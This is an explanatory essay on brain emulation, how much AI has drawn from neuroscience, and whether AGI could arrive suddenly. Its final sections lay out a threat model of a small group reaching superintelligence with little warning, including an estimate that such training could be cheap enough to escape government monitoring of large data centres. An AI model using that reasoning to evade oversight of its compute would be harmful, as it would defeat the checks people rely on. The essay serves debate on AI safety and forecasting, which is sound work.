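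By then, emulations would be poor value as workers. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. If it ran at five times human speed, which the author considers about the limit, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the $200 that a senior professional might charge. Other AI would presumably be cheaper still. There would be reason to build an emulation only for purposes that specifically require a human mind.

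### Whether to speed the work up

Safety is the main such reason. An emulation of a kind and sensible person might keep that person's values, whereas an AI built from scratch might have quite different ones. Mineault and colleagues add that an emulation might fail in ways that people recognise. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* describes this kind of benefit as the company's purpose.

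Byrnes doubts that emulation will arrive before other advanced AI, but he supports faster connectomics because he expects brain maps to reveal more about innate drives than about how the cortex learns. If people understood the cortex before those drives, even an emulation might be unsafe, because it could be as clever as the original person but lack the drives behind human kindness.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. Long before researchers could emulate a whole person, they would have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over several days. These could not serve as trustworthy digital people, but AI companies could use whatever made them intelligent. The critic points to Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist wants to find the brain's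 "core algorithm".

The critic also sees problems with several ways around this obstacle. A secret project is implausible because it would need too many people for too long. Leaving out the slow changes that produce learning would keep knowledge of those changes from AI companies, but the emulation might then be no more useful than existing language models. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make the emulation more capable but not more human, which would undermine the reason for trusting it.

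Byrnes and the critic disagree less about mapping than it seems. The critic partly accepts that connectomics could be an exception to the warning, because it doesn't directly try to work out how the brain learns. The evidence so far supports Byrnes on this point, since no map has revealed a new learning rule for the cortex. The warning applies more strongly to experiments that record neurons while an animal learns and then map them, because the results would also help anyone who wanted to copy the learning rule.

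The critic concedes that AI researchers have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not progressed far enough. That may be right, but this explanation makes the danger hard to test in advance.

Emulation is only one of eight approaches in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Mineault and colleagues note that people start wars and act on prejudice, so they would rather copy selected strengths, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, than whole minds. Some of their other proposals would not need an emulation at all:

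- training AI partly on recordings of human brain activity;
- using neuroscientists' methods to examine what happens inside AI systems;
- working out the brain's loss functions, including those behind social behaviour.

They prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but the two can be hard to separate. If Marblestone, one of the co-authors, is right about how much the brain's loss functions matter, discovering them might make AI both safer and more powerful.

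The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day and shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only about 0.3 months. The shorter wait would matter mainly if governments had paused other AI and the pause was in danger of collapsing.

Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months, and the chance of that is about:

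hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or 0.9% with Δ = 0.3 and T = 12. The author puts the chance that governments agree to a pause and that emulations would be useful during it at 1%, which reduces the overall chance of making a difference to about one in 11,000. That 1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 30%, the same $100 million would have a chance of up to one in 370 of delivering an emulation in time.

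## Whether general intelligence requires understanding neural circuits

AI development has so far needed little knowledge of neural circuits. Engineers took a few general ideas from neuroscience and psychology, mostly before 2000, and have used little more from either field to build systems that prove major theorems and write large programs. These systems are still worse than people at learning from little data, learning on the job and doing manual work. Some neuroscientists argue that the brain is the best place to look for the missing ideas, and they may be right even if AI could reach general intelligence without ideas from it.

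### Ideas that AI took from neuroscience

The artificial neuron is the oldest idea AI took from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each neuron is a logic device that is either on or off. They were trying to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation for AI by accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Their unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs of 0 or 1 and a threshold of 2, it switches on only when both are 1, which is logical AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt gave such units adjustable weights so they could learn.

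Image recognition has drawn more on brain research than any other part of AI has. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and in 1962 they described some cells that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one place and others that responded to the same angle anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes. Such convolutional networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after one won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012.

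The main idea of a convolutional network is to use the same detector everywhere in an image. If the image is 28 × 28 pixels and the detector covers a 5 × 5 patch, the detector fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and the network uses the same 25 weights in all of them. It would need 14,400 weights if each position had its own, and 451,584 if the detector at each position also covered the whole image. The cortex has no known way of keeping distant synapses identical, so even here engineers borrowed a general plan from the cortex and changed the details.

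Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has its roots in psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to their surprise, meaning the difference between the reward they expected and the one they got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this to predictions that unfold over time, and Sutton published temporal difference learning in 1988. The error that drives it is:

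δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward the program predicts from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program controlling a simulated rat predicts 5 units of food from a corridor. The rat finds none there but reaches a junction from which the program predicts 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so the program raises its estimate for the corridor.

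In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal an error of this kind. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, with Richards and colleagues, cites that paper as part of the direct line of inspiration for reinforcement learning, although it came out nine years after Sutton's. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that Sutton and Barto found the method independently, but still counts it among the insights that engineers extracted from neuroscience. The influence of experiments on animal behaviour is clearer.

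Replay, which mixes old examples into training, has a similar history. A network that trains only on new examples tends to forget the old ones. For example, a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might learn weights of 1 and 2, which output 5 for the input (1, 2). If it must then also output 3 for (1, 0), training on that example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 2, so the output for (1, 2) becomes 7. If the old example stays in the training, the weights settle at 3 and 1, which give the correct output for both inputs.

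Long-Ji Lin proposed this kind of replay for reinforcement learning in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. DeepMind made replay famous with a program that learned to play Atari games, which it described in a 2013 paper and more fully in 2015. The program trained on random samples of its recent play, and DeepMind described the method as biologically inspired.

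Attention has the weakest connection to neuroscience. When a transformer processes a word, it scores every word in view for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the only two words in view score 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and 0.12, so the result contains 88% of the first word's information and 12% of the second's. Brains use attention to ration a limited capacity, whereas a transformer does extra work to compare every word with every other. The 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues calls such networks only "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. On the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 198 Tony Zador*, 2024), Zador went further and called transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of neuroscience in AI.

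| Idea | Evidence from brains or behaviour | Early version in AI | Major effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Theory of neurons, 1943 | 1950s | 2012 |
| Convolutional network | Recordings from cats, 1962 | 1980 | 2012 |
| Reinforcement learning | Theory of animal learning, 1972 | 1980s | 2013–2016 |
| Replay | Recordings from rats, 1994 | 1992 | 2013–2015 |
| Attention | Models of human vision, 1998 | 2010–2014 | 2017 |

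None of these ideas came from a connectome. Hubel and Wiesel suggested how the cells they studied might connect, but they inferred this from recordings. The first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, that of the worm C. elegans, appeared in 1986, after the first convolutional network, and played no part in the later ideas.

The discoveries in the cat's cortex took 50 years to transform image recognition, and Rescorla and Wagner's theory took about 40 to lead to programs that mastered Atari games and Go. Much of the delay was due to slow computers and small datasets. A useful idea from a brain map could therefore be put to use much faster today, though this isn't evidence that such an idea exists.

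### How much AI research still draws on the brain

When Zador was a graduate student in the late 1980s and early 1990s, he saw artificial neural networks and computational neuroscience as one field. They have since separated. Kim Stachenfeld, who works at both Google DeepMind and Columbia University, said in an interview that neuroscience-inspired AI isn't really what is going on now (Middlebrooks, 2024, *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*).

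Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, looked in the citations of scientific papers for the remaining connections between neuroscience and AI. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concludes that the link is real and growing but narrow. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, while neuroscience mostly supplies AI with classical concepts. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience in how they work.

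Two commentaries on this analysis, both on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, suggest that neuroscience deserves more credit. One argues that citations miss the people who carried ideas from one field to the other. This is a fair point, because someone trained in neuroscience may use what they learned without citing it. The other commentary points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience and to features of current AI that resemble the brain. Resemblance is weaker evidence, because engineers can reach the same solution independently, as Sutton and Barto did.

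AI may now influence neuroscience more than neuroscience influences AI. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and that neuroscientists should study them more. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It appeared with a prediction that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. If that order is right, AI could become very capable before neuroscience helps it in return.

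### The case that AI needs neuroscience

In 2022, Zador and 26 co-authors, including Sussillo, Marblestone and the deep learning pioneers LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, made the best-known case for studying neural circuits. They argued that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as adapting to new situations and generalizing from few observations, already exist in the circuits that animals use to sense and move. Those circuits have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is very recent. In their view, if AI could match a mouse's perception and movement, the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

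"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't distinguish its conversation from a person's. In the new test, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with the abilities of worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists already study the neural circuits of all these animals.

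The 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about 70 researchers and programme managers. It names three gaps that its authors think scaling alone is unlikely to close:

- AI can't handle the physical world.
- It can't learn continuously from experience.
- It uses too much energy and data.

It also argues for funding neuroscience as a hedge. Companies have put nearly all their money into transformers, and somebody needs to have alternatives ready if that approach stalls, whether in three years or in fifteen. This is a good reason to fund neuroscience even for someone who expects transformers to succeed.

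The historical part of that argument is weaker. The paper says that AI's major architectural ideas all originated in academic research and that industry only scaled them up. Academics introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, but most of the people who designed the transformer in 2017 worked at Google.

Jain and Lichtman regard the brain as the only proof that general and efficient intelligence can exist. They suggest that a detailed map of regions involved in navigation, language or planning could lead to AI that does those tasks well by imitating the regions. They also hope to learn from the brain's sparse activity and economical wiring. But a single example of such intelligence can't show that there is no other way to achieve it, and they don't claim that it does.

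Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who supports brain mapping, doubts that language models will reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that groups of people invented language, mathematics and technology without examples to learn from, while language models start from an enormous record of what people have already worked out. He expects superintelligence to need learning algorithms more like the brain's. This doesn't imply that anyone has to study neurons, because AI researchers could reinvent those algorithms, as they did with temporal difference learning.

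### The case that computing power is enough

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay, Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computing power win in the end. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but as computers became cheaper, programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs. A design based on how the brain seems to work might be overtaken in the same way.

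Computer vision is a good test because the convolutional network is the clearest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into patches and fed them to a transformer, which had hardly any of the structure that Fukushima and LeCun had built into their networks. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The structure borrowed from the cat's cortex was therefore a substitute for data, and it became unnecessary once there was enough.

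Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, looked to the brain for ideas for 50 years. He now suspects that AI researchers may have already taken most of the inspiration they could from it, and that backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain does, because it packs more knowledge into fewer connections.

However, the bitter lesson doesn't rule out a contribution from neuroscience. Sutton argued against building in knowledge of particular subjects. A learning rule from the brain could be the kind of general method he recommends, and it would also benefit from more computing power. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton himself called language models a dead end because they don't learn from their own experience.

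### What AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that the proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

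Progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was just as surprising. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd recalls predicting a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September.

AI models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have completed some much larger projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

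These results are strong evidence against some of what Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022. They described language models as very poor at some kinds of reasoning and thought it quite likely that AI needed new inspiration from nature. Reasoning has since improved enormously, and none of this is publicly known to have come from recent neuroscience. Developers built larger models, but they also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let them reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning came partly from studies of animals, but developers didn't need a map of a neural circuit to use it.

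Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to training AI, though. A computer can check a proof or run a test, so developers can train a model on a huge number of problems and score every attempt. A manager or a nurse may not learn for months, or ever, whether a decision was right. Success in mathematics is therefore only moderate evidence that the same methods will work for every kind of intellectual job.

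The results don't refute Byrnes either, since his claim is about superintelligence. But a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. A person guided part of the work, though, so the proof doesn't show that a model could have built the necessary mathematics alone.

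### Learning from little data

By the age of 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for data-efficient language models, limited its entries to the same amount of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many as the child has heard.

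This comparison leaves out everything the child sees. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total. If each fibre carries one byte per second, they deliver about 115 terabytes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly the first four years of life. At four bytes per token, Llama's training text comes to 60 terabytes. By this measure, a small child has received more data than the language model. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so vision probably doesn't explain how people learn from so few words.

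Evolution may have given children a head start. Zador and colleagues point out that engineers usually start with random weights, while an animal's genome specifies rules for building brain areas that have useful structure before any learning begins. The human genome is too small to contain much more than rules. Its 3.1 billion letters, at two bits each, hold about 775 megabytes. Describing a human brain's synapses takes 2 petabytes, about 2.6 million times as much. So evolution can't have passed on a finished set of synaptic weights like the ones a company releases with a trained model. It must have passed on a compact recipe of learning rules, initial structure and innate drives.

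The brain learns so much from so few words that it probably contains something valuable to engineers, who have no method that can do the same. But they may not need one, because companies can often buy or generate more data. A program that writes and checks its own mathematics problems, for example, doesn't run out of examples.

The usual examples also exaggerate the gap. The 2026 paper contrasts a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with a language model that needs practically the whole internet. But the child has spent years learning to see, and a trained model can pick up a new category or an invented word from a few examples in its prompt. A fair comparison would match the child's first years with the model's training, or the first few dogs the child sees with the few examples in the prompt.

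### Learning on the job

A doctor learns from every patient, while the weights of an AI model generally stay the same after its release. Developers compensate by letting a model search documents, keep notes or read a very long text. According to the 2026 paper, these methods imitate memory without real learning. Searching a document has no lasting effect on the model's knowledge, and further training can damage what it learned earlier, just as the unit with two weights lost its first answer.

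Some models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears about 21,000 a day, so these models can take in about as many words at once as the child hears in five weeks. That is enough for many projects, but it is far short of the years over which a new employee keeps improving.

The brain seems to solve this problem with several kinds of memory. The hippocampus can store an event after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many events. Replay during sleep gradually passes memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. Neuromodulators help control when and how much synapses change. Zador and colleagues want engineers to build AI with similar parts.

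It is unclear how much additional circuit detail would help. Neuroscientists set out the theory of fast and slow memory systems in 1995, and AI researchers have tried versions of it without solving the problem. The theory may lack an essential detail that a brain map or recording could supply. For example, the elephantnose fish pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, and a detail like that might matter. Or engineers may find their own solution, since companies have a commercial reason to want one.

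Zador and colleagues also blame AI's design for its tendency to make things up. They say that current models have no record of what they have and haven't experienced, and so can't tell when they don't know something. Recent measurements suggest that this problem is easier to fix than their explanation implies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. One would not expect such large differences if the tendency came from a basic flaw that all language models share. Google doesn't appear to have needed new neuroscience to achieve its lower figures.

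### Physical skill

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess is easier for computers than walking or recognising a face. Zador and colleagues think this still holds, and write in their 2026 paper that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen if it has to crack the eggs and separate the yolks itself.

Their explanation is that brains and bodies evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and tendons store and release energy so that the brain has less to control. The brain also divides up the work. When a person turns their head, a reflex steadies their gaze within about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast to involve the cortex. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days and passes the new setting to the fast circuit. Engineers could use the same principle in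 a robot by having a slow system learn the settings for a fast one that controls movement.

Robots have nevertheless improved without copying neural circuits. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though they often made mistakes. Their controller was a model trained on images, language and robot movements. Self-driving cars are another partial exception to the claim that AI can't interact with the physical world. Waymo reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had been in far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

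Some of the remaining gap comes from hardware and data rather than intelligence. Better algorithms can't give a robot a sense of touch if its fingers have hardly any sensors. Robots also have no collection of recorded hand movements to learn from that is comparable to the text on the internet. Neuroscience could help with both the design of bodies and the division of control, but cheaper sensors and more robot data are alternative ways to narrow the gap.

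### Energy

Training a leading model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to the 2026 paper, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years the brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training one model takes as much energy as 14,000 brains use in that time. The gap has widened since GPT-3, a model from 2020. Zador and colleagues put the energy for training it at just over 1 gigawatt-hour, which is what about 290 brains use in 20 years.

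A company trains a model only once, however, and can then run many copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. If 100 million people use the model, training it uses 500 watt-hours per user, as much as a brain uses in 25 hours. Running the model takes more energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. In that time, a model can write a page that would take a person half an hour. A long project with many AI agents uses vastly more energy than a single request, so neither brains nor models are more efficient at every task.

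The brain uses less energy than computers partly because its synapses both store information and help to compute with it, while most computers spend a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor. It also saves energy by keeping few neurons active at once, about 0.1% according to the 2026 paper. Engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips that work more like the brain and stay idle until a signal arrives. These chips can save a lot of energy on suitable tasks, but in 2022 Zador and colleagues conceded that they had no killer application and were far less useful than ordinary chips.

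Ordinary AI has also become sparser. Many large models now activate only some of their parameters at each step, although Zador and colleagues describe transformers as using all their billions of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) for each token.

Energy efficiency affects who can afford AI and where it can run, but it doesn't determine whether general intelligence is possible, as long as somebody will pay for the electricity. Lower energy use would let companies run more or larger models on the same budget, so an idea from the brain that made AI a hundred times more efficient would matter a great deal even if AGI already existed.

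### Necessary, sufficient or useful

A single AGI built without an understanding of neural circuits would disprove the claim that AGI requires one. Failing to build AGI without that understanding proves very little, because something else might be missing. The claim has become much less plausible since 2022, as engineers have overcome one supposed limit of language models after another by other means.

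Neuroscience may once have been necessary for AI, since people might not have invented artificial neural networks without McCulloch and Pitts's theory of the neuron. But engineers already have that idea, so its past importance doesn't imply that they need to know more about the brain today.

A complete understanding of the human brain would be sufficient for AGI, given enough computing power, because engineers could then build a working copy. Partial understanding may not be enough. Zador recalled on the podcast that many vision scientists after Hubel and Wiesel spent decades describing what cells in each visual area respond to, and thought that this would explain vision. Computer vision turned out to be much harder than simply building a system out of such cells, and it worked well only with far more computing power and effort. Experiments with copied fly wiring have likewise produced small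 networks with narrow skills.

The claim that neuroscience is useful is much easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary. Even a modest insight into data efficiency could save billions of dollars. Neuroscience might also make AI safer. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) suggests that engineers could learn from how a small set of wants, such as hunger, keeps lasting control over the rest of an animal's much larger brain. A language model could be extremely capable without anything like hunger, so this would help engineers control AI rather than make it more intelligent.

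Connectomes might be useful as a testbed. Zador and colleagues propose "digital twins" that combine a simulated brain with a simulated body. They estimate that a coarse twin of the mouse brain is feasible within five years, a twin based on a primate's connectome in ten, and a working twin of the human brain in twenty. These dates look optimistic, given that nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The larger twins won't help build AGI if it arrives before they do.

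### How the answer depends on the definition of AGI

People who disagree about neuroscience often have different goals in mind:

| What AGI has to do | Does it require understanding neural circuits? |
|---|---|
| Match experts at intellectual work with checkable answers | No, judging by the results of 2026 |
| Do any intellectual job, including one that takes months to learn | Probably not, but learning on the job is unsolved |
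| Also do physical work as well as people and animals | Unclear, since better bodies and more data might be enough |
| Do all of this on about 20 watts | Perhaps, and the brain is the only working example |
| Think in the same way as a person | Very probably, since someone has to know what to reproduce |

Zador and colleagues' embodied Turing test belongs in the third row, and their concern with energy belongs in the fourth. Someone impressed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is usually thinking of the goal in the first row. The two sides can each be right about their own goal and still seem to disagree about AGI.

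AGI falls in the second row if it means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. That requires learning a job over several months, because much intellectual work depends on experience that nobody has written down, but it doesn't require clearing a dinner table or running on 20 watts. A discovery about the brain's learning rule is therefore most likely to matter for continual learning. But engineers could also achieve continual learning with longer memories, frequent retraining or a new learning method of their own. They can test such ideas in days or weeks, while studying a single brain circuit can take years.

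## Whether a breakthrough could come suddenly

If the brain uses a simple and powerful learning rule that nobody has found yet, discovering it could transform AI within a year or two and surprise almost everyone. Byrnes has made the most detailed case that something like this will happen. His case doesn't depend on anyone finishing a brain map, though, and a map is unlikely to trigger such a jump. Other kinds of AI may reach general intelligence first.

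### What people have predicted

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects a small group to develop superintelligence "with essentially no warning". He expects only the final stage to be sudden, and guesses that getting from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence will take "two years on the high side, and zero on the low side". He thinks the new, brain-derived kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, between 2030 and 2050. He doubts that anyone will get there sooner, though he doesn't rule it out.

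Other people who believe in a simple learning rule expect a longer delay. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* predicts that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit in a handful of scientific papers, and that it would run at scale on computers within ten years of publication. It also predicts that within another ten years, a start-up could afford to run the algorithm at a scale beyond the smartest human. If the delay approached 20 years, the world would have plenty of time to notice.

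Some forecasts link rapid progress in AI to brain mapping. One amateur forecaster expects AGI within two years of the first complete map of a mammal's brain, and chose a mammal because the fly map had not led to major advances in AI. *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay in The Transmitter by a former manager of the MICrONS programme, proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion. It predicts that the institute could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, then use what it learned to "rapidly develop language models with improved reasoning capabilities".

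That prediction differs from Byrnes's in almost every respect. The institute would employ hundreds of researchers, its maps would be public milestones, and the result would be a better version of existing AI. None of this would arrive without warning. The essay supports its commercial case with the 12 companies that MICrONS researchers founded, which raised $170 million. Those companies are good evidence that such programmes produce useful technology, but they don't show that a mapped circuit can improve a language model. Language models have meanwhile become much better at reasoning without the maps.

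### A uniform cortex

Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that begins with random weights. He describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so each unit would have about 160 neurons.

There is good evidence that cortical tissue is flexible. In 2000, neuroscientists reported that they had rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, and that cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. But the cortex isn't completely uniform. For example, the layer that receives most incoming signals is thick in the visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. Byrnes also says that the cortex needs help from other structures, such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. The evidence therefore fits a general learning method with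 local variations better than 100 million identical copies.

If the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes thinks, mapping more of it should matter less. At 160 neurons per unit, the 120,000 neurons of the MICrONS sample would already contain about 750 units. Neuroscientists have not been able to work out the learning algorithm from them, and Byrnes expects a map of the cortex to show mostly the results of training. The breakthrough he fears is the discovery of an algorithm, which he thinks will probably come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. They could succeed without a new map.

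### What the genome can hold

The next part of the argument is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The genome has 3.1 billion letters, which hold about 775 megabytes at two bits each. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has at most one bit for every 16,000 of them. The genome can therefore hold only compact instructions for growing a brain that learns.

This calculation is correct, but it shows less than it seems to. At 40 characters per line, 775 megabytes holds about 19 million lines of code. Evolution seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, and much of that concerns other organs, such as the liver and skin, but a tenth is still equivalent to about 2 million lines. A recipe that long could include hundreds of separate mechanisms. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery to read it, so the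 genome alone isn't a complete description of how to build a brain.

Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Their genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters of DNA, or about 9 megabytes, and most of those differences probably have no effect. This suggests that evolution made few changes to turn an ape's brain into one that could invent farming and computers. The comparison doesn't show how complicated the ape's brain already was.

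A short recipe can also be very hard to find. A 20-digit number takes only 66 bits to store, but a computer that tried a billion numbers a second would need over 3,000 years to try them all. Scientists don't search blindly, but we can't estimate from the size of the genome how long their search will take.

### A simple core that language models lack

Byrnes concludes from these premises that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" yet to be discovered. He argues that people can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help from a more intelligent species, so some algorithm can do this. He believes language models will never do this, no matter how much their developers add to them.

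His explanation is that language models get nearly all of their power from imitating human text. This makes them capable very quickly, but it is unclear how to improve them much beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not produce grammar on its own.

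The example shows that people don't learn only by imitation. Language models no longer do either, because developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes knows about this training and believes it won't be enough, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. This is probably the weakest point in his case, because the models have improved so much since he wrote the essay.

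### Cheap training and a short final stretch

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn to think at a human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects this training to take at least 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than the about 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

A thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 is 2 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a training run of that size would take one chip about 14,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $28,000. Ten chips would finish in two months. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this, and a government that monitored only large data centres would not detect them.

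Byrnes's most unusual premise is that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and a hundred could do it in four months if the work divided neatly. AI 2027, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

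Byrnes gives three main reasons for expecting so little work:

- **Learning from scratch.** AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to bring it to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to take it far beyond. A brain-like system would also have to work its way up without copying human text, so Byrnes thinks that anything able to reach human understanding could soon pass it.
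- **Room for improvement.** Engineers could add more artificial neurons, run them faster and make copies that share what they learn.
- **Existing neuroscience.** There are about 100,000 papers on how the brain works in detail. Byrnes expects them to become much more useful once somebody understands the general idea, because engineers who got stuck could look up how the brain solves the problem.

He admits that the early work could be very hard. He starts counting the 30 person-years when the method is already clearly relevant to AGI, and he thinks most of the difficulty comes before that. Decades of slow progress would therefore fit his theory whether or not a sudden jump followed, which makes the theory difficult to test in advance.

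### Why a weaker version might come first

A reply posted under Byrnes's essay makes what is probably the best objection. Before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have a worse version of the same method that needs far more computing power, which AI companies have. If an early version were 1,000 times less efficient, the training run above would cost $28 million instead of $28,000, and a large AI company could easily pay the higher price. The critic therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before the gaming-card version exists.

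The critic also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation. The brain doesn't learn by predicting trillions of words of text, but an engineer could train a brain-like system that way. This would give the system useful abilities while its own learning method was still weak, and people would see it improve.

Go provides evidence for both sides. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from around the level of the world's thousandth-best player to beyond the best. That looks like Byrnes's scenario. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, with help from human games and hand-written rules, so anyone following the field had plenty of warning.

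The critic estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computing power. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above it. Closing that gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. When AI in general matches top humans, the critic expects gains of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, closing the whole gap would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times as much computing power. Even AI companies can't increase their computing power that much overnight, so part of the gain would have to come from better algorithms, which take time to develop.

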